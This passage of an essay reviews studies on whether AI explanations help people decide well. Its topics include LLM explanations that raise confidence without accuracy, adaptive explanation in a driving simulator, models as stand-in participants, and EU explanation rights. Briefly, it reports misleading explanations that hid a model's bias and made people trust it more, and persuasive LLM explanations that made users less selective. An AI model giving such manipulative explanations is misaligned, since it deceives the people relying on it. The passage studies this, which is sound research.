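People can also prefer the explanations that help them decide well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that paid science and engineering students for each correct answer. Two used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools.

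In the first puzzle study, 27 students answered each question three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heat map of the puzzle.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

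Seeing the AI's answer improved students' accuracy (p < 0.001) but not their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence (p = 0.01) but not their accuracy (p = 0.96). With 27 people, the study could have missed a small benefit from the explanation. But the AI was wrong often enough for a more noticeable benefit to be possible. The screen told students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, while percentages in the appendix imply that it was right in only about 108 of the 206 puzzles analysed there. A useful explanation should have helped students reject some of the wrong answers, and on average these explanations did not.

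For the second puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five equal groups. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each possible answer did not significantly change accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Students rated the probabilities as the clearest form of support, and the group that saw them also had the highest accuracy, although the differences between the four groups with AI may be due to chance.

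The written explanations did much better on the logic questions. Four groups of 20 students each answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them.

| What students saw | Correct overall | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Rated understanding | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | (not rated) | (not rated) |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 |
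| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 |

Students with the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group (p < 0.001) and were the only group to exceed the AI's accuracy of 60%. They also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, though the difference in trust was not significant. A designer who relied on these ratings would have made the right choice. Even so, these students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

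The paper reports identical test results for accuracy and for correcting wrong advice, which is probably a copying error. We therefore can't be sure that the difference in correcting wrong advice is significant. The advantage in accuracy is large, and separate comparisons between the groups confirm it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. The studies also used different models, explanations and questions, so we can't isolate the reason. Another possible reason is that a logic question contains everything a student needs to check each step of the explanation and notice where it goes wrong. If being able to check matters, our applicant would benefit more from being told about a debt she can compare with her bank statements than from a factor weight she can't check.

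In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when its predictions came with language-model explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or with the prediction alone. The explanations made people less selective about when to follow the AI.

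### Why people like explanations that don't help them

One reason is that checking an explanation takes mental effort, which people tend to avoid. Two experiments from 2025 fit this account. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, which concerned predictions about business processes, people were most satisfied with explanations in the form of rules and found them easiest to understand. Counterfactual explanations helped them perform the task but scored lower for satisfaction and simplicity. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* also found that people considered counterfactuals less understandable. Of the explanations tested, counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy, but the improvement fell just short of the study's own threshold, so this result is only suggestive.

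Effort alone can't explain people's preferences, because they sometimes prefer the longest explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 698 people each read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. They generally liked the most complete explanation best, even though they found it harder to tell which parts were important. But they only ranked the explanations and didn't have to use them, which may encourage the why-not mentality.

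People may also think an explanation has taught them something because it was easy to read. Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study of university teaching in which students thought they had learned more from easy, passive lessons, but tests showed that they had learned more from demanding, active ones. A similar effect may explain why Cohen and colleagues' students became more confident without becoming more accurate, a result that also resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

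An explanation can also feel like a check that someone else has already done. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded where people looked while deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan. They valued the explanations, but accepted about as many suggestions as before and felt no more confident. The study interprets this as people using the explanation for reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves. Eye movements don't show what people were thinking, but someone who looks less at the plan has less chance of finding a mistake in it.

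People's existing beliefs also affect which explanations they prefer. Of the 698 comments that participants wrote for Ahn and colleagues, 135 mentioned particular facts that made them like or dislike an explanation. Some participants preferred an explanation because it named what they already thought was decisive. One person who had read about the refused loan wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem". Employment and income each came up 17 times in the comments on that scenario. People mentioned such facts less often for medical decisions, perhaps because they had fewer firm opinions about blood pressure than about money.

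The 135 comments came from surveys in 2022, and not all were about agreement with prior beliefs; some objected to explanations that used age, gender or marital status. The study also didn't measure how well anyone understood or decided, so it can't show that explanations that fit people's beliefs mislead them. But they could. Our applicant thinks that income decides who gets a loan, so a notice about the missing £15,000 would make sense to her at once. A table of debts might seem irrelevant, although it is the only version that could help her get the loan. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a related finding that interactive explanations, which let people choose what to explore, can reinforce their biases.

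Finally, people often can't tell whether an explanation has helped. Someone who follows wrong advice without noticing has no reason to rate the explanation poorly. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations people could act on with ones that looked like explanations but contained no useful information. People performed very differently with the two kinds but were equally satisfied with both. Their satisfaction depended more on how well they had done than on which explanation they got. They seem to have credited the explanation with their own success, so a user who finds the task easy might praise an explanation that contributed nothing.

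High ratings for clarity don't guarantee that an argument is correct. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, had 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rate the reasoning that language models had written for medical calculations. The ratings were more closely related to how reliably the reasoning led other models to the same answer than to how often that answer was correct. The study compared only four sources of reasoning, and the raters often lacked the medical expertise the problems required, so this is at most a hint that people can find a wrong argument clear.

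A false explanation can even make people trust a system more. Buçinca and colleagues' 2020 paper cites an experiment in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias as when accurate ones revealed it. A bank that chose between notices by asking which one people trusted more could choose the one that best hid the bank's mistakes.

### Needs stated beforehand

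None of these experiments asked people what explanations they needed and then tested whether receiving them helped. Driving-simulator studies have compared ways of choosing which explanations to give people, but few studies seem to test whether people benefit from the explanations they said beforehand that they needed. Much of the advice to ask users first therefore rests on the largely untested assumption that people know which explanations will help them.

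*Selective Explanations* (2023) comes fairly close to testing this. Participants gave input that the system used to select what its explanations would contain. In one version, this input could be open-ended. Participants then judged a fixed set of reviews with the AI's help, and the researchers compared them with people whose explanations had not been adapted.

People who had given input found the explanations more useful and felt they understood the AI better. They were also somewhat quicker, but found the task more mentally demanding because of the extra work. Their decisions were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.09), and they did not rely significantly less on wrong advice (p = 0.06). The people who gave open-ended input had the lowest accuracy and relied most on wrong advice. That might be chance, or it might be because people find it harder to question explanations that match their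 own ideas.

The study still does not test stated needs, because giving input that shapes an explanation is not quite the same as answering "What would you need explained?" People might also be good at naming the kind of explanation they need, such as where the data came from, but poor at choosing what should go into it.

A direct test would be fairly simple. A bank could ask people whether they would rather see factor weights or the debts on record if it refused them a loan. It could then show them refusals based on invented files, some listing a debt that accompanying documents showed had been paid off. A random half would get the explanation they had asked for, and the rest would get the other one. If those who got their choice found more of the false debts, their stated needs would have been a good guide. If they were only more satisfied, the bank would know not to rely on those stated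 needs when deciding what to put in its refusal notices.

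## Choosing explanations by preference, by performance or by both

Suppose the bank ran this test and found that most applicants asked for the factor weights, but that those who saw the debts on record found more of the false debts. The bank could give applicants the explanation they prefer, give them the one that works better, or try to combine the two. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2024) compared these options in a driving simulator.

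### Sentences, pictures and decision trees

Participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city laid out as a grid. At each junction, an AI assistant suggested a direction and explained why, but the participant decided where to go. Roadblocks left only one best route. About 30% of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the correct direction and gave an irrelevant reason, for example that it hadn't rained the night before. Silva and colleagues told participants about such reasons in advance, so the experiment tested how well people could spot them in different kinds of explanation.

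Each explanation was a sentence, a picture of the road with important parts highlighted, or a decision tree. In the first study, 30 people made three trips with each kind. They liked the sentences best and the decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice significantly less often with the sentences than with the pictures, so a designer choosing between those two could have relied on people's preferences.

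The decision trees took the longest to read, but people who made a mistake with them were less likely to make another straight afterwards (p = 0.001 compared with sentences). Silva and colleagues think a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. If so, trees may be the best explanation for learning from mistakes, even though they were the least popular. However, the study reports no significant advantage for trees in rejecting wrong advice.

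Participants also showed no sign of performing best with their own favourite. This is weak evidence, because a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest link, especially if most of them had the same favourite. The sentences may also have had an unfair advantage, because there were only six and a few participants said they found it easier to memorise the correct explanations than to look for irrelevant reasons. For the second study, the researchers increased the number of sentences to 47.

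Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, found that some people strongly preferred a kind of explanation that the majority did not. The second driving study therefore let the assistant choose the kind of explanation for each person instead of giving everyone sentences.

### Mixing preference with performance

After every junction, people answered yes or no to whether they wanted more explanations of the kind they had just seen. The assistant recorded each person's answer and whether they had taken the right turn.

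The assistant used each record to set the probability of showing each of the three kinds of explanation. It first scored each kind by multiplying the number of bad results by the ratio of all results to good ones. Two "no" answers out of ten give 2 × 10/8 = 2.5, while five out of ten give 5 × 10/5 = 10, so the score rises quickly as people reject a kind more often. The assistant then divided the scores by the number of kinds with any bad results and converted them into probabilities with a standard formula called softmax, so that it showed kinds with lower scores more often.

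The probabilities based on people's answers are called d_P, for preference, and those based on their turns d_T, for task performance. The assistant mixed them as follows:

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how likely the person is to make a mistake. A neural network used the car's position, the goal, the nearest roadblock and the person's earlier choices to predict which way the person would go. λ was the probability the network gave to the predicted turn if that turn was right, and 1 minus that probability if it was wrong.

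Suppose someone's answers give d_P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for sentences, pictures and trees, and their turns give d_T = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). They like sentences but do best with trees. At the next junction, the network predicts a 75% chance that they will go the wrong way, so λ = 0.25. The chance of a sentence is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the same calculation gives 0.2 for a picture and 0.4 for a tree. If the network instead predicted a 90% chance that they would go the right way, the probabilities would be 0.66, 0.2 and 0.14, and they would mostly get sentences.

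The rule works less well when the network is unsure. If the network gives the two wrong turns probabilities of 40% and 25% and the right one 35%, λ is 0.6, so preference counts for more than performance even though a mistake is likely. Always setting λ to the probability of the right turn would avoid this.

A bigger limitation is that the assistant needs access to the right answer. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be hard to get outside a simulator. A bank could estimate d_T by learning from past cases which notices had helped people find errors. But if the bank knew that a particular applicant's file was wrong, it should correct the file rather than choose a better explanation.

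### What happened when the assistant followed preferences

Sixty people took part in the second study. Each used the mixed strategy and one other: preference alone, performance alone, a random choice of explanation, or sentences only. The table compares each alternative with the mixed strategy.

| Alternative | People | Approval during the task | Wrong advice accepted | Rating afterwards for meeting preferences |
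|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 12 | Higher (p = 0.02) | More (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Performance alone | 24 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | No significant difference (p = 0.15) | No significant difference (p = 0.96) |
| Random choice | 12 | No significant difference (p = 0.32) | More (p = 0.03) | Lower (p = 0.04) |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | No significant difference (p = 0.87) | No significant difference (p = 0.83) |

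When the assistant followed only their preferences, people approved of more of the explanations but accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes. Silva and colleagues report that these people also seemed less satisfied when they looked back. That difference was not significant, and they calculate that this comparison alone would have needed more than 60 people. The significant results are also fragile, because they come from groups of 12 and a large number of tests. The study also doesn't establish that the mixture is as good as sentences only, because 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

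The assistant that used performance alone ignored participants' yes and no answers, yet they rated it about as highly for meeting their preferences as the mixture. Silva and colleagues conclude that people didn't mind getting explanations they had rejected as long as they were making progress. This seems plausible in a simulator, where the researchers had given everyone the same goal. Someone with a different goal, such as learning to find their own way, might have minded more.

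Most participants were students, and nobody was in a real car. The assistant also chose only the form of an explanation. In the bank's case, such an assistant could decide whether our applicant sees a sentence or a chart, but not whether her debts appear in it.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Testing explanations on people is slow, and a bank might have dozens of draft notices to compare. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested whether AI models could replace human participants. They adapted five published studies of explanations, gave the tasks to 14 models, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order.

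| What people did in the original study | Average correlation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Said how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Learned to predict whether someone was over an alcohol limit | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Predicted people's incomes with an AI's advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Improved a medical prediction model by editing its data | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
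| Said whether they would make certain changes to get a loan | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, and every model's average across the five studies was positive. But the teaching, income and medical studies each compared only three conditions, and half the possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with the right one. In these studies, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model swapped two neighbouring conditions. If those were the best two, a designer who trusted the model would choose the wrong explanation. Two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.50 on the medical task.

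The film and loan studies also measured what people said they would do, so a model that reproduces those results predicts stated intentions, not benefits. In the loan study, the models' answers only had to show less willingness to make larger changes, as people's answers had.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a stand-in with wrong scores can still rank two explanations correctly, as long as its errors for them differ by less than the real gap between them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people find 60% of false debts with one notice and 50% with another. A model that finds 72% and 70% still ranks the notices correctly, because its errors of 12 and 20 points differ by only 8. If it finds 75% with the second notice, it gets the order wrong. This fits the finding that models reproduced large differences between explanations more often than small ones, but designers are most likely to need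 a test when the difference is small.

Models can also be too good at the task. In another part of the income study, people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The models did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left this part out of their main results. The same could happen with refusal notices, since a model that knows how often credit files contain mistakes might look for one whichever notice it reads. More capable models may therefore not be better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini, a small model, had the highest overall correlation, at 0.88, while the much stronger Claude 4.8 Opus reached 0.61.

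Kenny and colleagues recommend such tests as an addition to testing with people, not a replacement. A bank could reasonably use them to decide which drafts to show applicants first, but a poor result from a model would not justify discarding a draft that applicants had asked for.

### Who decides what counts as help?

Even a perfect test only measures how well an explanation serves a particular purpose, so someone has to decide what that purpose should be. One view is that explanations should be chosen by their measured benefit. People's approval can't reflect mistakes they never noticed, and in both the second driving study and Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to favour explanations with which they accepted more wrong advice.

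This argument is particularly convincing when a poor explanation harms someone other than the person using it. A loan officer may like an explanation that makes him quicker to accept wrong refusals, but the applicants who lose their loans have no say in which explanation he gets. His preference for a chart over a paragraph shouldn't count for much compared with that harm. Preference and performance don't always conflict, though. The students in Cohen and colleagues' study did best on logic questions with the explanations they rated highest.

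The other view is that people are the best judges of their own goals, and that a test of accuracy replaces those goals with the researcher's. Langer and colleagues argued in 2021 that explainable AI succeeds only if it gives its stakeholders what they want from a system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists their five groups of stakeholders: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators.

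According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, Langer and colleagues also distinguished between whether a system has a desired property and whether people can tell that it does. For example, our applicant wants the bank to base its decision on correct records, and she wants to be able to check that it has. If the bank corrected its records without telling her, it would satisfy only the first wish, yet it would still score perfectly in an experiment that counted only correct decisions.

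Researchers have not paid equal attention to everyone's goals. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) examined 58 papers for what stakeholders needed from explanations. Twenty-one papers covered debugging or improving a model, which is mostly work for developers, but only six covered understanding what information the model uses. If researchers also choose which benefits to measure, they may well neglect the people whose goals they have studied less.

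Accuracy doesn't capture some goals, such as contesting a decision. An applicant may study the reasons for a refusal, decide they are fair and drop the matter. The explanation didn't change the decision or correct an error, but it let her make up her own mind. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed also objected to how a decision treated a person, which better accuracy would not address.

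These goals may still be measurable. A bank could count how many applicants with a valid complaint recognise that they have one, and how many without one avoid a pointless appeal. It could also ask applicants whether the notice treated them with respect, since they can judge that better than their own errors. The two sides disagree mainly about who should choose what to measure.

### Rights to an explanation in EU law

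EU law has made part of this choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling that this amounts to a right to an explanation. An automated credit assessment had rated a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company that ran it refused to explain why, citing trade secrets among other reasons. The court required the company to explain the procedure and principles behind the result in a clear and accessible form.

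BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues from this and other rulings that an explanation must at least enable people to exercise their other rights, such as the right to complain, and that what else they do with it is up to them. BEUC is a federation of consumer organisations and naturally favours a broad reading, but Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) also tells businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. BEUC also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see them. On that reasoning, our applicant's notice should show her debts even if she never asks about them and most readers would rather see something else.

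Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also believe that the decision adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights, so whether the right applies depends partly on their own judgement. They can then ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness.

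This right's status is less clear than its wording. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect a few days earlier. Its text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules for classifying systems like the bank's as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, but it is uncertain how useful that article is before those rules apply. The Omnibus also largely exempts systems already on the market by that December date unless their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps its old system might avoid the article for years.

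Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. For a refused applicant in the EU today, the GDPR is probably more useful.

Under Article 86, people generally have to ask for an explanation, and those who have misunderstood a decision may see no reason to ask. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. This would help people who don't know what to ask, but only if the explanation includes what they are missing. The "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 could mean the five factors that counted most or the records behind those factors, and applicants could be satisfied with a list of factors when they need to see the records.

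### People set the aims, experiments choose the means

A natural compromise is to ask people what they want to achieve, then use experiments to find the explanation that best helps them achieve it. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes a similar idea from researchers who suspect that data scientists struggle to discuss explanation techniques with stakeholders. They suggest discussing people's goals instead, much as Taylor's librarians did.

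The compromise would have worked well in the driving study, because everyone wanted to reach the destination and people seemed content to let the assistant choose the explanations that got them there. The compromise is harder to apply when people have several aims. Suppose that, of 100 refused applicants, a notice with a counterfactual helps 30 get a loan next year, while a notice listing the debts on record helps 8 correct an error and get a loan this month. An experiment can produce both numbers but can't show which result is better. The bank could print both explanations and test whether people still read them, but if they don't, someone has to decide which aim matters more.

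Silva and colleagues made a similar decision by letting performance outweigh preference whenever a mistake seemed likely. The people affected could make such decisions themselves, as the citizens' juries did when they weighed accuracy against explanations.

People may also care how an explanation achieves its purpose. The explanation that works best on average can also be a poor one for a particular person. An applicant who is blind, for example, can't use a chart. If two explanations work about equally well, the bank has little reason not to let people have the one they prefer. If one works much better, the bank could show it first and let people click through to the other.

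The most serious difficulty is that people's aims depend on what they already believe. If the bank asks our applicant what she wants from the notice, she may say she wants to know how to earn enough to qualify. An experiment based on that aim would favor the counterfactual, and she would try to raise her income by half. The compromise would have failed her even though she had stated her aim and the experiment had identified the explanation that best served it.

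The bank would do better to ask what she needs the loan for and when. She doesn't have to know anything about credit files to answer that she needs the money by spring. The bank could then test which notice helps the most people get a loan they qualify for by that date. But the notice listing the debts on record would do best only if some of the test files contained false debts, and someone who knows how credit files go wrong would have to think of including them.
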